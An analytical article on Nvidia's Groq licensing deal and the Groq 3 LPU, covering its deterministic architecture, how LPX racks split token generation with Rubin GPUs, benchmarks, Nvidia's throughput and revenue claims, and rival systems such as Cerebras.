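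Stanciuc (2026) points out in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that this reply defends the outcome but does not explain why Nvidia chose this form of deal. But she also expects the case to be hard to prove, because enforcers would normally have to show that Nvidia had gained control of Groq, which a non-exclusive licence does not give it. Groq still exists, and its engineers are free to work elsewhere. These facts would hold even if Groq could no longer compete as it once did.

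Nvidia's own accounts support the senators on one point. If most of the price was for Groq's workforce and its future work, most of what made Groq valuable did move to Nvidia. How much competition the deal removed is harder to judge. The senators cite Groq's claim that its chips are up to ten times as energy-efficient as GPUs, but Patel and colleagues argue that LPUs on their own are uneconomical for serving tokens at scale, and Groq had shipped only one generation of chips in its nine years. But its newest chip was developed enough for Nvidia to build a product around it within months, and OpenAI's interest suggests that at least one very large customer took Groq seriously.

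### From Rubin CPX to the LPU

Nvidia built its AI business on GPUs that can do both training and inference. This worked well while its largest customers were mainly concerned with training, but rivals have found it easier to compete in inference, where a chip can specialise in running finished models. Warren and Blumenthal cite a McKinsey forecast that inference will make up more than half of AI workloads by 2030. They also quote an email in which Huang told employees that Nvidia planned to integrate Groq's "low-latency processors" to serve more kinds of inference and real-time work.

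Nvidia first tried to design its own specialised inference chip. In September 2025 it announced the Rubin CPX, a GPU for prefill that was to use GDDR7, the cheaper memory found in graphics cards, because prefill gains little from expensive HBM. But a normal Rubin GPU is good at prefill too, and StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX* (2026) says that the CPX did not seem to offer much beyond it, except perhaps faster attention.

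By March 2026 the LPU had replaced the CPX in Nvidia's plans, but the two chips suit different work. The CPX was designed for prefill, with plenty of arithmetic capacity and fairly slow memory, while the LPU is for decode and has very fast memory but little arithmetic capacity. The LPU can't do the CPX's planned job, so prefill stays with the Rubin GPUs. StorageReview's statement that the CPX rack "evolved into" the LPX rack is therefore easy to misread. 3DTested's *Nvidia's $20 billion Groq deal produces its first chip* (2026) describes the change better when it says that the LPU displaced one of Nvidia's own chips from the roadmap.

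Nvidia had good reasons to switch from a prefill chip to a decode chip. A prefill chip lowers the cost of work that GPUs already do well, while a decode chip can reach speeds that GPUs cannot. Prefill has also become a smaller part of the work, partly because systems now reuse the KV cache for text that many requests begin with, such as a long set of instructions. StorageReview notes that Anthropic charges six times its regular price for a faster version of its service, which is evidence that some customers will pay for speed but doesn't show how big that market is.

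### How the chip works

*Think Fast* (Abts, Ross and colleagues, 2020) described Groq's first chip, called a Tensor Streaming Processor. The Groq 3 LPU still follows that design. Groq grouped the circuits by function, in strips called slices that lie side by side across the chip, whereas most processors consist of many similar cores, each able to do several kinds of work.

| Slice | What it does |
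|---|---|
| Matrix (MXM) | Multiplies the model's weights by the numbers for each token |
| Vector (VXM) | Does arithmetic on one number at a time and converts number formats |
| Switch (SXM) | Rearranges data, for instance by rotating or transposing it |
| Memory (MEM) | Stores weights and intermediate results in SRAM |

Instructions travel vertically within a slice, while data travels horizontally, east or west, from one slice to the next. The data moves in vectors of 320 numbers. Each vector advances exactly one step, or hop, per clock cycle and never waits in a queue. The compiler, which translates a model into instructions for the chip, can therefore work out when a vector will arrive by counting the hops.

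As an example with invented numbers, suppose a memory slice sends out a vector in cycle 100 and the matrix slice is 10 hops to the east. The vector arrives in cycle 110, so the compiler schedules the multiplication for that cycle. If the multiplication takes 20 cycles and the next step happens in a vector slice 6 hops back to the west, the compiler schedules that step for cycle 136. The compiler fixes the time and place of every operation in this way, and the chip then carries out the schedule without changing it.

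A GPU keeps copies of recently used data in caches, and a read takes much longer when the data is not there. The exact time each step will take is therefore unpredictable, so the GPU has circuits that decide what to run next while the program is running. It hides the waiting time by switching to other work, which it can do only if there is plenty available. The LPU has no caches. Its compiler decides which bank of SRAM holds each number, and every read takes a known time.

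Groq explains the design by saying that machine learning involves a lot of parallel work that maps easily onto hardware, and that software can control a simple, deterministic processor very precisely. Feed-forward networks suit this design well because their matrices never change size. Attention suits it less well because each user's KV cache has a different length and grows with every token. Mixture-of-experts models add another difficulty because the experts a token needs are not known until the token arrives. At Hot Chips, Nvidia's engineers acknowledged that they have to fit this changing work into a schedule fixed in advance.

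*A Software-Defined Tensor Streaming Multiprocessor for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2022), another paper from Groq, extended the method from the single processor in *Think Fast* to large networks of chips. The compiler schedules the links between chips just as it schedules the arithmetic. Packets need no address, because the receiving chip already has instructions for handling whatever arrives in a given cycle. The chips' clocks drift apart slightly, so the link protocol has to correct the drift predictably.

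StorageReview compares this arrangement to an assembly line. Each group of chips keeps its own part of the model's weights in SRAM, does its part of the calculation and passes the result to the next group. Only these intermediate results, which are small compared with the weights, travel between chips.

Predictable timing also makes power use predictable. An ordinary chip can suddenly draw more current, which makes its voltage dip. The LPU's bursts of work are known in advance, so its software can request the current ahead of time. ServeTheHome reports from Hot Chips that this reduced the voltage dips by 60%. The compiler can also spread work across the chip to avoid hot spots.

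Another benefit is that the LPU always gives exactly the same result for the same calculation, because it adds numbers in a fixed order. On GPUs the order can vary between runs, which can change the last digits because computers round most results. Groq says that the chip adds up 320 products before it rounds, which makes 16-bit inputs nearly as accurate as 32-bit ones.

### The LP30 compared with a Rubin GPU

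| | Groq 3 LPU (LP30) | Rubin GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 0.5 GB of SRAM | 288 GB of HBM4 |
| Memory bandwidth | 150 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s (22 TB/s in March 2026) |
| Time to read the whole memory once | 3.3 microseconds | 15 milliseconds |
| Arithmetic in FP8, without sparsity | 1.2 petaflops | About 17.5 petaflops |
| Scale-up bandwidth | 2.5 TB/s | 3 TB/s (3.6 TB/s in March 2026) |

The LP30 has 96 links to other chips, each signalling at 112 gigabits per second. At that rate, 90 links would provide the 2.5 TB/s that Nvidia lists, counting both directions. Patel and colleagues note that only about 100 of the 112 gigabits carry data, which would reduce the figure to about 2.25 TB/s.

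The main difference between the chips is the ratio of arithmetic to memory speed. In Erdil's formula for decode, a chip is in balance when reading the weights takes as long as doing the arithmetic. The number of users at which this happens is

b = p·C / (2·B)

where p is the number of bytes per weight, C the arithmetic speed and B the memory bandwidth. With 8-bit weights, the result is 4 users for the LPU and about 460 for the Rubin GPU. An LPU can thus keep its arithmetic circuits busy with a handful of users, when a GPU would leave nearly all of its own idle. Above four users, however, the LPU runs out of arithmetic, while the GPU can keep adding users to the same reading of the weights.

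Llama 3 70B, for example, has 70 GB of weights in an 8-bit format. A Rubin GPU needs 3.6 milliseconds to read them, which limits a single user to about 270 tokens per second. Holding the same weights takes 140 LPUs, each of which reads its share in 3.3 microseconds. If the LPUs work strictly one after another, the total is 0.47 milliseconds and the limit is about 2,100 tokens per second. Dividing each layer among several LPUs that work at the same time would be faster. These limits leave out the KV cache and the time for moving data between chips.

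It takes 140 chips to generate one user's answer about eight times faster. If the chips work strictly in sequence, 139 of them are idle at any moment unless they are processing other users' tokens. Each additional user needs a KV cache, but the model's weights leave little SRAM for it. Patel and colleagues see this as the basic weakness of chips that rely on SRAM, which are very fast for each user but produce few tokens in total for their cost.

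The LPU is bad at storing data, serving many users and handling work whose size keeps changing, while the GPU is bad at serving a few users very quickly. Nvidia therefore uses both to produce each token, with the GPUs computing attention and the LPUs in the LPX rack running the feed-forward networks.

### Three generations of LPUs

Groq finished designing its first LPU in 2020. GlobalFoundries made the chip on a 14-nanometre process, when most competing AI chips used TSMC's 7-nanometre process. According to Patel and colleagues, this was a sensible choice for a young company because the older process was well understood and Groq mainly wanted to prove that its architecture worked. Groq could also advertise a chip made and packaged entirely in the United States, while its competitors depended on Taiwan for processors and South Korea for HBM.

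The second generation never became a product. Groq designed it for SF4X, one of Samsung's 4-nanometre processes. Patel and colleagues report that the chip malfunctioned because its circuits for sending data between chips could not reach the advertised 112 gigabits per second. This fault is worse for an LPU than for a GPU, which can still run a fairly large model on its own if its links are slow. An LPU holds only half a gigabyte, so it can do almost nothing useful without other chips.

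The third generation is the LP30. Its links run at the speed the second-generation chip failed to reach, and Patel and colleagues say the problem appears to be fixed.

| | First generation | Third generation (LP30) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM | 230 MB | 500 MB | 2.2-fold |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 0.75 petaflops (whole numbers) | 1.2 petaflops (FP8) | 1.6-fold |
| Bandwidth to other chips | 0.33 TB/s | 2.5 TB/s | 7.6-fold |

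These are modest gains in memory and arithmetic for a chip that arrives six years later on a much newer process. Patel and colleagues attribute most of the performance improvement to the new process and say the layout is very similar to the first chip's, with a large area for SRAM and a small one for matrix multiplication. The big change is in the links between chips, which makes sense because every large model has to be split across hundreds of them.

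Nvidia describes the LPX rack as "co-designed" with the Vera Rubin NVL72, which must refer to the rack and software rather than the chip. Patel and colleagues state that Nvidia had no part in the chip's design, and the launch came only 82 days after the deal, while designing a processor takes years. The chip also lacks Nvidia's 4-bit NVFP4 format, a sign of its separate origin. Nvidia plans to add the format in a minor revision, the LP35.

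### Manufacture by Samsung

Samsung makes the LP30 on SF4, a 4-nanometre process, and at the launch Nvidia planned to ship the chip in the third quarter of 2026. Samsung's involvement began with Groq's failed second generation. At the time, its foundry business, which makes chips to other companies' designs, was struggling to find customers for its most advanced processes and had won little AI processor work. Patel and colleagues say that Groq chose Samsung because of favourable terms and the prospect of investment. Samsung became a major investor in Groq's August 2024 funding round and invested again in September 2025, three months before the Nvidia deal.

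The deal turned Samsung's order from Groq, a start-up with one failed chip, into a place in Nvidia's main data centre platform. That is valuable for a foundry that needs well-known customers, but it may not last, because the planned LP40 is to move to TSMC. Groq had intended to use TSMC for its fourth generation, so Samsung would probably have lost the work even without Nvidia.

The accounts differ on who buys the chips from Samsung. ServeTheHome writes that Nvidia buys its LPUs from Groq, while Patel and colleagues say Nvidia is bringing the chip into production. The second account fits the deal better, because Nvidia licensed the technology and bought no existing products. The plant that makes the LP30 is also uncertain. Patel and colleagues name Samsung's factory in Austin, Texas, for the second generation, which would have let Groq keep advertising an American-made chip, but the third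 generation may be made elsewhere.

Patel and colleagues describe the Groq 3 chip as almost as large as a chip-printing machine can expose at once, or roughly 800 square millimetres. A standard 300-millimetre silicon wafer has room for about 60 such chips. An LPX rack contains 256, so it takes about four wafers if every chip works and about seven if 60% do. A thousand racks would need roughly 4,000 to 7,000 wafers. The share of working chips may be higher than for other chips of this size, because much of the Groq 3 is memory, and designers can give memory spare rows to replace faulty ones.

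### Does the chip add to the supply of AI hardware?

A Rubin GPU requires TSMC's 3-nanometre process and eight stacks of HBM4, both of which are scarce. The LP30 requires neither, and because it is a single piece of silicon, it also does not need the advanced packaging that joins a GPU's dies to its memory. Patel and colleagues conclude that Nvidia can make LPUs without giving up any GPUs, and that the LPUs give it extra capacity that nobody else can get.

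The first part of this seems right. The second part is too strong, because other companies can also order 4-nanometre chips from Samsung, which was looking for customers, though they lack a finished AI processor designed for that process. The rack also uses scarce memory. Nvidia lists 12 TB of DDR5 for each LPX rack, and DDR5 comes from the same few manufacturers as HBM.

A more serious limitation is the amount of silicon that SRAM chips need to hold a large model. StorageReview calculates that feed-forward networks account for nearly 98% of DeepSeek R1's size. In FP8 they take up about 670 GB. Three Rubin GPUs, with six large compute dies in total, could store that much, while the same task would require more than 1,300 LPUs, which would fill over five racks and use at least 20 wafers. Those LPUs would have about 3,500 times the memory bandwidth of the three GPUs. That can make them worthwhile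 for a provider that sells very fast answers, but they are a poor way to make up for a shortage of GPUs.

In the arrangement that Nvidia emphasises, LPUs also depend on GPUs for prefill and attention, so they add supply by speeding up output from racks that still use TSMC's 3-nanometre chips and HBM. Patel and colleagues point out that moving the feed-forward networks to LPUs frees the GPUs' HBM for KV caches, which would let each GPU serve more users. For DeepSeek R1 this effect is small on a full NVL72, because a single copy of the feed-forward weights takes up only about 3% of the rack's 20.7 TB of HBM. The saving would matter more with larger models or smaller groups of GPUs.

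Power is a bottleneck as well as chips, and by Nvidia's own "AI factory" reasoning it limits what a site can produce. ServeTheHome reports that Nvidia's system produces fewer tokens per watt as it shifts more work to LPUs, and that GPUs remain the most efficient choice for maximizing total output. LPUs can therefore add output for an operator that has spare power but can't get enough GPUs, but an operator that has run out of power would have to give up some total output to use them and charge enough for the faster tokens to make up for the loss.

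## How LPX racks and Rubin GPUs share the work of generating tokens

An LPX rack holds 256 Groq 3 LPUs and works beside one or more Vera Rubin NVL72 racks. Nvidia supports several ways of dividing a model between the two kinds of rack. In the arrangement it promotes most, the data for each new token moves from the GPUs to the LPUs and back in layer after layer of the model, so generation speed depends on how long these transfers take as well as on how fast the chips are.

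### Inside the LPX rack

| | Groq 3 LPX | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 256 LPUs | 72 GPUs |
| Fast memory | 128 GB of SRAM | 20.7 TB of HBM4 |
| Memory bandwidth | About 40 PB/s | 1.4 PB/s |
| Arithmetic in FP8, without sparsity | 0.3 exaflops | About 1.3 exaflops |
| Links between processors | 640 TB/s | 216 TB/s |

The LPX rack reads its memory nearly 30 times as fast as the NVL72 but holds less than 1% as much data. Its processors, called LPUs, connect directly to one another without switch chips, and each can pass on data meant for a different LPU.

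In the layout that Patel and colleagues describe, each LPU has four links to each of the 15 others in its tray, and two links to one LPU in each of the 15 other trays. Nvidia's 640 TB/s figure is based on these 90 links per chip. If the connections between trays pair LPUs one to one, data can travel between any two LPUs in at most two hops. Each chip has four more links to neighbouring racks.

This layout assumes 16 trays with 16 LPUs each, whereas Nvidia described 32 thinner trays with eight LPUs each in March 2026. Patel and colleagues considered the eight-chip tray close to Groq's old server design and predicted that Nvidia would not ship it. ServeTheHome's *Decoding the Future of Inference At NVIDIA* reported that Nvidia had marked the tray's specifications as preliminary. When production began in August, StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* described a double-height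 tray with 16 LPUs, though a picture caption in the same article still lists eight. The production trays therefore more likely have 16 LPUs, but the rack's totals are the same with either layout.

Each tray also contains FPGAs, chips whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture. The FPGAs translate between the LPUs' own links and the Ethernet network that leads to the GPUs. They also handle a difference in timing, since LPUs follow a schedule fixed to the clock cycle, while the exact moment a GPU finishes a step or an Ethernet packet arrives is unpredictable. ServeTheHome reports from Hot Chips that Nvidia's engineers found this connection trickier than it looks.

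### One token in one layer

Attention-FFN disaggregation (AFD) means running attention on one kind of chip and the feed-forward networks on another. Patel and colleagues credit the technique to MegaScale-Infer from ByteDance and Step-3 from StepFun, which both predate Nvidia's system.

The GPUs handle prefill and keep the KV cache. During decode, a new token then goes through these steps in each layer of a mixture-of-experts model:

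1. A GPU computes the token's query, key and value, adds the key and value to the cache in its HBM, and computes attention over the whole cache.
2. A small network called the router chooses the token's experts, for example 8 out of 256.
3. The GPU sends the token's numbers over Ethernet to the LPUs that hold those experts. Engineers call this step dispatch.
4. The LPUs run the experts, reading the weights from SRAM.
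5. The LPUs send their results back to the same GPU, which combines them and starts on the next layer.

After the last layer, the system picks the next token and the loop starts again. A model with 60 layers needs 60 round trips between the GPUs and the LPX racks for every token. At 400 tokens per second, the system has 2.5 milliseconds per token, or about 42 microseconds per layer, to compute attention, run the experts and send data in both directions.

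In August Nvidia wrote that the racks exchange data once per "full-attention layer", so models with fewer of these layers need fewer exchanges. Many recent models use full attention in only some layers. The other layers attend to a short stretch of preceding text and have small caches, so the LPUs can presumably run them without the GPUs.

If this loop handled only one batch of requests at a time, the GPUs would sit idle while the LPUs worked, and vice versa. Suppose that attention takes 10 microseconds per layer, the experts take 10, and each crossing takes 3. A batch then needs 26 microseconds per layer, and each kind of chip works for only 10 of them. With two batches, the GPUs can compute attention for one while the LPUs run the experts for the other, and then the batches swap. Each kind of chip then works for 20 of every 26 microseconds. A third batch would fill the remaining gaps, but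 the cycle would grow to 30 microseconds and every user would get slower answers.

Patel and colleagues call this ping-pong. It keeps the hardware busy during the crossings, but each token still has to wait for them and takes 26 microseconds per layer. Over 60 layers that comes to 1.6 milliseconds, or about 640 tokens per second for each user. Nvidia promises on its product page that the connection between the racks will "reduce latency to near zero", which can't be literally true. At 1,000 tokens per second, each layer has to take less than 17 microseconds, and two crossings of 3 microseconds would use up more than a third of that.

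This division of work reduces how much the LPUs have to store in their small memory. An expert needs only its fixed weights and the current token's activations, so the LPU doesn't have to keep any extra data after processing each token.

Nvidia's Dynamo software selects which requests go to the LPUs. It can factor in how quickly a customer needs an answer, so ordinary requests can stay on the GPUs, where they cost less.

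### Other ways to combine the racks

| Arrangement | GPUs | LPUs | What crosses between the racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFD | Prefill and attention | Feed-forward networks | Each token's numbers, in every full-attention layer |
| Separate prefill and decode | Prefill | All of decode | The KV cache, once per turn |
| Speculative decoding | The main model | A small draft model | Draft tokens and corrections |

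Letting the LPUs do all of decode avoids the crossings between GPUs and LPUs in every layer, but the weights and every user's KV cache then have to fit in the LPX racks. In an 8-bit format, the weights of Llama 3 70B leave 58 GB of a rack's SRAM free, enough for one user with a context of 128,000 tokens, whose 16-bit cache takes up 43 GB. Caches can overflow into the DDR5 memory attached to the FPGAs, which is far slower than SRAM.

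In speculative decoding, by contrast, a small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in a single pass. It can do this because it can process several known tokens together, as it does in prefill. Checking four tokens takes barely longer than producing one, since the GPUs fetch the weights only once for all four. The main model accepts the guesses up to the first wrong one and replaces that one with its own token. With the right rule for accepting guesses, the output is as good as if the main model had generated every token itself.

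If each guess has a probability a of being right, and the draft model makes k guesses, the average number of tokens per pass is

1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ

With a = 0.5 and four guesses, this gives 1.9 tokens. Patel and colleagues write that speculative decoding usually yields 1.5 to 2 tokens per step.

Faster drafting helps only up to a point. Suppose the main model needs 5 milliseconds per pass, which would limit it to 200 tokens per second on its own. If a GPU drafts four tokens at half a millisecond each, the speed rises to about 280 tokens per second. If an LPU drafts them at a tenth of a millisecond each, the speed rises to 360, and even instant drafts would allow only 390. More accurate guesses would help more, with the LPU version reaching 620 tokens per second at a = 0.8. LPUs could also improve the guesses, because they are fast enough to run a larger, more accurate draft model in the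 same time.

Speculative decoding also sends less data over the network than AFD. The racks keep separate KV caches and exchange only a few tokens per pass, while AFD sends thousands of numbers per token in layer after layer. Speculative decoding needs fewer LPX racks too. Patel and colleagues estimate that a draft model takes up tens of gigabytes, which would fit in a single rack.

### When delay becomes the limit

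Gemma 4 31B, an open model that Google released in April 2026, shows what changes when a model moves from HBM to SRAM. Its 31 billion parameters take up 31 GB in an 8-bit format, and because it has no experts, a GPU has to read all of them for each token. At the 22 TB/s of bandwidth that Nvidia advertised in March, a Rubin GPU could generate at most about 710 tokens per second for one user without speculative decoding. At the lowered 19.2 TB/s, the limit is about 620.

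An LPX rack that spreads the weights over all its chips reads them in 0.8 microseconds. If nothing else took time, it would write more than a million tokens per second. In practice, the chips have to combine their partial results several times in every layer, and each exchange takes

transfer time = fixed delay + data / bandwidth

For one user, sending a result of 5,000 bytes takes about 3 nanoseconds at the speed of a Rubin GPU's NVLink connection. In Erdil's model, the fixed delay for establishing a route and synchronizing sender and receiver is closer to 3 microseconds, or about 900 times as long, so more bandwidth would make almost no difference to the total time.

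The table below applies this to a model of Gemma's size, assuming 60 layers and Erdil's four exchanges per layer. It leaves out the KV cache and the arithmetic.

| Hardware | Delay per exchange | Reading the weights | All 240 exchanges | Tokens per second, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Rubin GPU | None | 1,615 µs | 0 µs | 620 |
| 8 Rubin GPUs | 3 µs | 202 µs | 720 µs | 1,080 |
| 72 Rubin GPUs | 3 µs | 22 µs | 720 µs | 1,350 |
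| 256 LPUs | 3 µs | 1 µs | 720 µs | 1,390 |
| 256 LPUs | 1 µs | 1 µs | 240 µs | 4,150 |

Using nine times as many GPUs raises the limit by only a quarter. Despite its very high memory bandwidth, an LPX rack would be hardly any faster than an NVL72 if it had the same delays as the GPUs, so its advantage for a small model depends on keeping each exchange short.

On many networks, even a small transfer begins with a request and a confirmation, and it may then have to wait for other traffic. LPUs avoid these delays because they follow a fixed schedule set by the compiler. The schedule also lets an LPU start sending the result of a matrix multiplication as soon as it has 320 bytes, while it computes the rest. One link carries 320 bytes in about 23 nanoseconds.

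A model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 GB in an 8-bit format, which fills the SRAM of about eight LPX racks, or 2,000 chips. A two-trillion-parameter model needs 16 racks. But the direct links between LPUs join only four racks in the design that Patel and colleagues describe. According to CRN, Ian Buck told reporters that customers could combine "more than 1,000 LPUs". At 8 bits, 1,000 LPUs have enough SRAM for about half a trillion parameters.

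AFD can avoid this limit. Each token returns to the GPUs after every layer, so the LPUs that hold one layer don't need a direct link to those that hold the next. An operator could give each group of four racks its own share of the layers. The planned LP35 chip should also help, because its 4-bit format would halve the number of racks needed.

### The Artificial Analysis test

Artificial Analysis, a company that measures the speed and quality of AI services, published the first outside benchmark of an LPX system in August 2026. The system ran Gemma 4 31B at a median speed of 3,431 tokens per second with 100,000 tokens of context and 3,382 with 10,000.

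The speed hardly depends on context length, as expected from the design. At 3,431 tokens per second, each token takes about 290 microseconds. Even if KV caches filled all the SRAM not used by the weights, the rack could read them in less than 3 microseconds.

Nvidia (2026) announced that LPX was four times as fast as the nearest alternative. The runner-up was a Cerebras system at 882 tokens per second, according to Pixel Magazine's *Groq 3 da Nvidia dispara tokens* (2026). But StorageReview points out that Artificial Analysis tested LPX on a private, unreleased system in one of Nvidia's own data centres, while the competitors' numbers come from public services with paying customers. A service that shares its hardware among many users will usually be slower for each of them than a demonstration system. Cerebras might therefore do better in a private test, though probably not four times better.

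Nvidia also ran a coding benchmark, SPEED-Bench, on the same model and measured a median of 4,767 tokens per second, with speeds above 5,500 on a fifth of the tasks. Because the system's steps always take the same time, the variation probably comes from speculative decoding, which yields more tokens per pass when the text is easy to guess, as code often is. Differences in how the two benchmarks count tokens may also contribute. If the Artificial Analysis result also relied on speculative decoding, each pass took longer than 290 microseconds, and the one-microsecond exchange time in the table above is too low.

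Total output matters more to the economics than the record. Nvidia's engineers said at Hot Chips that one LPX rack can decode 11,000 tokens per second with this model, enough for only three users at 3,431 tokens per second each. The earlier estimate for Llama 3 70B put the limit of a single Rubin GPU at 11,600 tokens per second for 64 users with short contexts. Llama's 4-bit weights are about as large as Gemma's 8-bit ones. Real systems reach only 20–50% of such limits, so it would probably take two to five GPUs to match the total output of the rack's 256 LPUs, and their users would get answers far more slowly.

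This supports Patel and colleagues' view that LPUs alone are uneconomic for serving tokens at scale. At $1 per million tokens, 11,000 tokens per second would bring in $40 an hour for the whole rack. An operator would need to charge many times that price or find another use for the rack.

The test also provides no evidence for Nvidia's claims about trillion-parameter models. Gemma fits in one rack even at 16 bits, with space left over for caches. It has no experts, so the system didn't have to handle a different choice of experts for each token. Nvidia doesn't specify which arrangement the test used, but a model of this size doesn't need AFD, and the LPUs could have done all of decode. A two-trillion-parameter model would need 16 racks, constant traffic to the GPUs over Ethernet and a schedule that handles changing experts. Artificial Analysis didn't measure power or cost.

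Nvidia's own figures for such a model are still projections. Its August post shows a curve for a hypothetical version of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B, scaled up to two trillion parameters. Nvidia said then that more models and results for LPX combined with the NVL72 were coming. In *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference*, Jon Peddie Research says the larger test is how LPX works with Vera Rubin at production scale, and at what cost.

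### Up to 35 times the tokens per megawatt

Nvidia claims the combined racks deliver "up to 35x" the throughput per megawatt of a GB200 NVL72. In Nvidia's technical posts, this figure applies to a mixture-of-experts model with two trillion parameters and a context of 400,000 tokens, at 400 tokens per second per user. CRN reported that Buck, in a briefing, cited a model with one trillion parameters and 500 tokens per second. These are different tests, though they may be neighbouring points on the same chart.

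CRN also reports that the combined racks would produce 300 tokens per second per megawatt. This can't be right, since it would not be enough for even one user at 500 tokens per second. At Buck's price of $45 per million tokens, that output would bring in $49 an hour, which might not pay for the electricity. The intended number was probably 300,000, which would be enough for 600 such users per megawatt.

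If so, the GB200 would produce a thirty-fifth of that, about 8,600 tokens per second, which is enough for 17 users. Each GB200 rack has 36 boards that use 3,000 watts each, so a megawatt powers at most nine racks. Each rack of 72 GPUs would therefore serve only about two users, which means the baseline is a system running very close to its limit.

Measurements suggest that GB200 may not be able to reach 400 or 500 tokens per second per user. In the comparison by Ibarra and colleagues, neither Blackwell rack reached 350 on DeepSeek R1, with a much shorter context and a model a third of the size of the one in the projection. The projected GB200 result at 400 or 500 is therefore likely to be close to zero, and dividing by such a small number can give almost any multiple.

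The next table shows how much the LPX racks themselves could add by estimating how many users one NVL72 can serve at different speeds with a two-trillion-parameter model. It assumes 4-bit weights, 8 of 256 experts per token, and a KV cache of 40 GB for each user's 400,000 tokens. On their own, the GPUs read both weights and caches, and they lose time to 240 exchanges per token, each taking 3 microseconds. They can hide some or all of that loss by alternating batches. With LPX, the GPUs read only the caches.

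| Tokens per second, each user | GPUs alone, delays not hidden | GPUs alone, delays fully hidden | GPUs with LPX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 43 | 64 | 86 |
| 800 | 11 | 28 | 43 |
| 1,200 | 2 | 18 | 28 |

These upper limits ignore the time tokens take to reach the LPUs and the power the LPX racks use. The improvement from LPX is between a third and a doubling at 400 tokens per second, and up to 14-fold at 1,200 tokens per second if the GPUs can't hide their delays. This fits Nvidia's Hot Chips presentation, in which ServeTheHome noted an improvement of up to five times at the highest speeds.

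At 400 tokens per second, then, most of the factor of 35 would have to come from the GB200's poor performance at that speed and from the better Rubin GPUs. LPX probably contributes most at speeds that GPUs cannot reach at all, where a ratio between the two would be meaningless.

### Ten times the revenue

Nvidia's promise of up to ten times the revenue compares Vera Rubin with LPX to a GB200 NVL72, per megawatt. Without LPX, the company promises up to five times. By Nvidia's own estimate, then, adding LPX doubles the revenue. The product page lists the assumed prices:

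| Service | Price per million tokens | Model | Stored context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 32,000 tokens |
| Medium | $3 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | 128,000 tokens |
| High | $6 | GPT-MoE, 2 trillion | 128,000 tokens |
| Premium | $45 | GPT-MoE, 2 trillion | 400,000 tokens |
| Ultra | $150 | GPT-MoE, 2 trillion | 400,000 tokens |

The last three rows use the same model, so a customer who moves from $6 to $45 pays 7.5 times as much for a longer context and faster answers.

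LPX could still pay for itself at lower prices. Suppose a site earns five units of revenue without LPX, and ten when it uses a quarter of its power for the fast service. The other three quarters would still earn 3.75 units, so the fast service would have to earn the remaining 6.25. Without LPX, that quarter of the power would have earned 1.25 units, so the fast service would break even at a fifth of the assumed revenue. If the assumption is that all its tokens sell for $45, it would break even by charging $9, or by selling only a fifth of the tokens at $45. The cost of the LPX racks would raise this threshold, but Nvidia has not published their price.

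The price is much less likely to stay at $45. If a megawatt produced 300,000 tokens per second, it would bring in $48,600 an hour at that price. A megawatt supplies about 400 Rubin GPUs, which Ibarra and colleagues estimate together cost around $1,500 an hour to own and run. Even if the LPX racks multiplied that cost several times, competitors would have a strong incentive to undercut the price. The tenfold figure is more plausible as an estimate for the first providers to offer fast tokens than as a lasting return on the hardware.

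There seems to be demand for speed, especially in coding. OpenAI's engineers reportedly found Nvidia's GPUs too slow for its coding tool Codex, whose users complained about the wait. An employer may gladly pay for faster answers when a well-paid programmer is waiting for an agent to finish, but a service that summarises documents overnight has no reason to.

Huang told the GTC audience that installations could consist of up to 25% Groq chips, according to More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes*. It is unclear whether he meant a quarter of the racks, which would be one LPX for every three NVL72s, or a quarter of the processors, which would be one LPX for every 11 or so. ServeTheHome reports that Nvidia prescribes no fixed ratio. The 16 LPX racks that hold a two-trillion-parameter model would go with 48 NVL72 racks if the share is counted in racks and about 170 if it is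 counted in processors, so AFD with a model of this size is for very large operators.

### Cerebras and other rivals

Nvidia's main competitor for fast inference is Cerebras, which makes a single chip out of a whole silicon wafer. Data can cross the wafer without leaving the chip, so Cerebras avoids many of the exchanges between chips that LPUs need. Its WSE-3 has 44 GB of SRAM, however, and a model that outgrows it must be split across wafers, which then have to exchange data too. A trillion parameters at 8 bits would take about 23 wafers.

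In a May 2026 post, Nvidia argued that concentrating a lot of memory on one chip only postpones the networking problem until models and contexts grow. The point is fair but convenient for Nvidia, which had not yet demonstrated its own network with a trillion-parameter model.

Cerebras presented a newer system, the CS-4, at the same Hot Chips conference. Hart (2026), in *Enterprise AI Inference Groq LPX vs Cerebras CS-4*, reports that it reaches 2,100 to 2,500 tokens per second on Llama 3.3 70B and runs an especially fast version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That Llama model is more than twice the size of Gemma 4 31B, so the gap between Cerebras and LPX may be much smaller than the factor of four in Nvidia's announcement. Cerebras also claims up to 30 times the speed of GPUs, but its own Llama figures are eight or nine times the limit of about 270 tokens per second for a single Rubin GPU running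 a 70-billion-parameter model in an 8-bit format.

The OpenAI service matters because it runs a leading commercial model on Cerebras hardware, while the LPX benchmark used a small open model. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, is pairing its own Trainium 3 chips with Cerebras's WSE-3, according to daily.dev's *Nvidia slaps Groq into new LPX racks for faster AI response*. A customer who wants one kind of chip for prefill and a faster one for decode therefore does not have to buy either from Nvidia.

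## The Vera CPU rack

LPX racks speed up only the part of an agent's work in which the model writes tokens. Suppose that in each step an agent spends eight seconds writing and two seconds waiting for a tool, such as a compiler or a database. If the writing becomes ten times faster, the step takes 2.8 seconds, and the tool accounts for 71% of that. Running the tool on a CPU 1.5 times as fast would shorten the original step by 7% but the new one by 24%. The parts of a job left at their old speed limit the total gain, a principle known as Amdahl's law, which Nvidia cites in its case for Vera.

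### Running the code that models write

Compilers, databases and web browsers follow long chains of instructions with many decisions, where each step depends on the one before. GPUs are bad at this kind of work because they get their speed from doing the same operation on thousands of numbers at once.

Nvidia illustrates the division of work with a tiny program called hello.c:

1. The model, running on GPUs, decides to compile and run the program and writes the necessary command.
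2. The agent's software passes the command to a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the system so that faulty code can do little damage.
3. A CPU core compiles the program, runs it and returns its output, "Hello, world!", with a code that means there were no errors.
4. The GPUs read this result as new input, and the model writes its next step.

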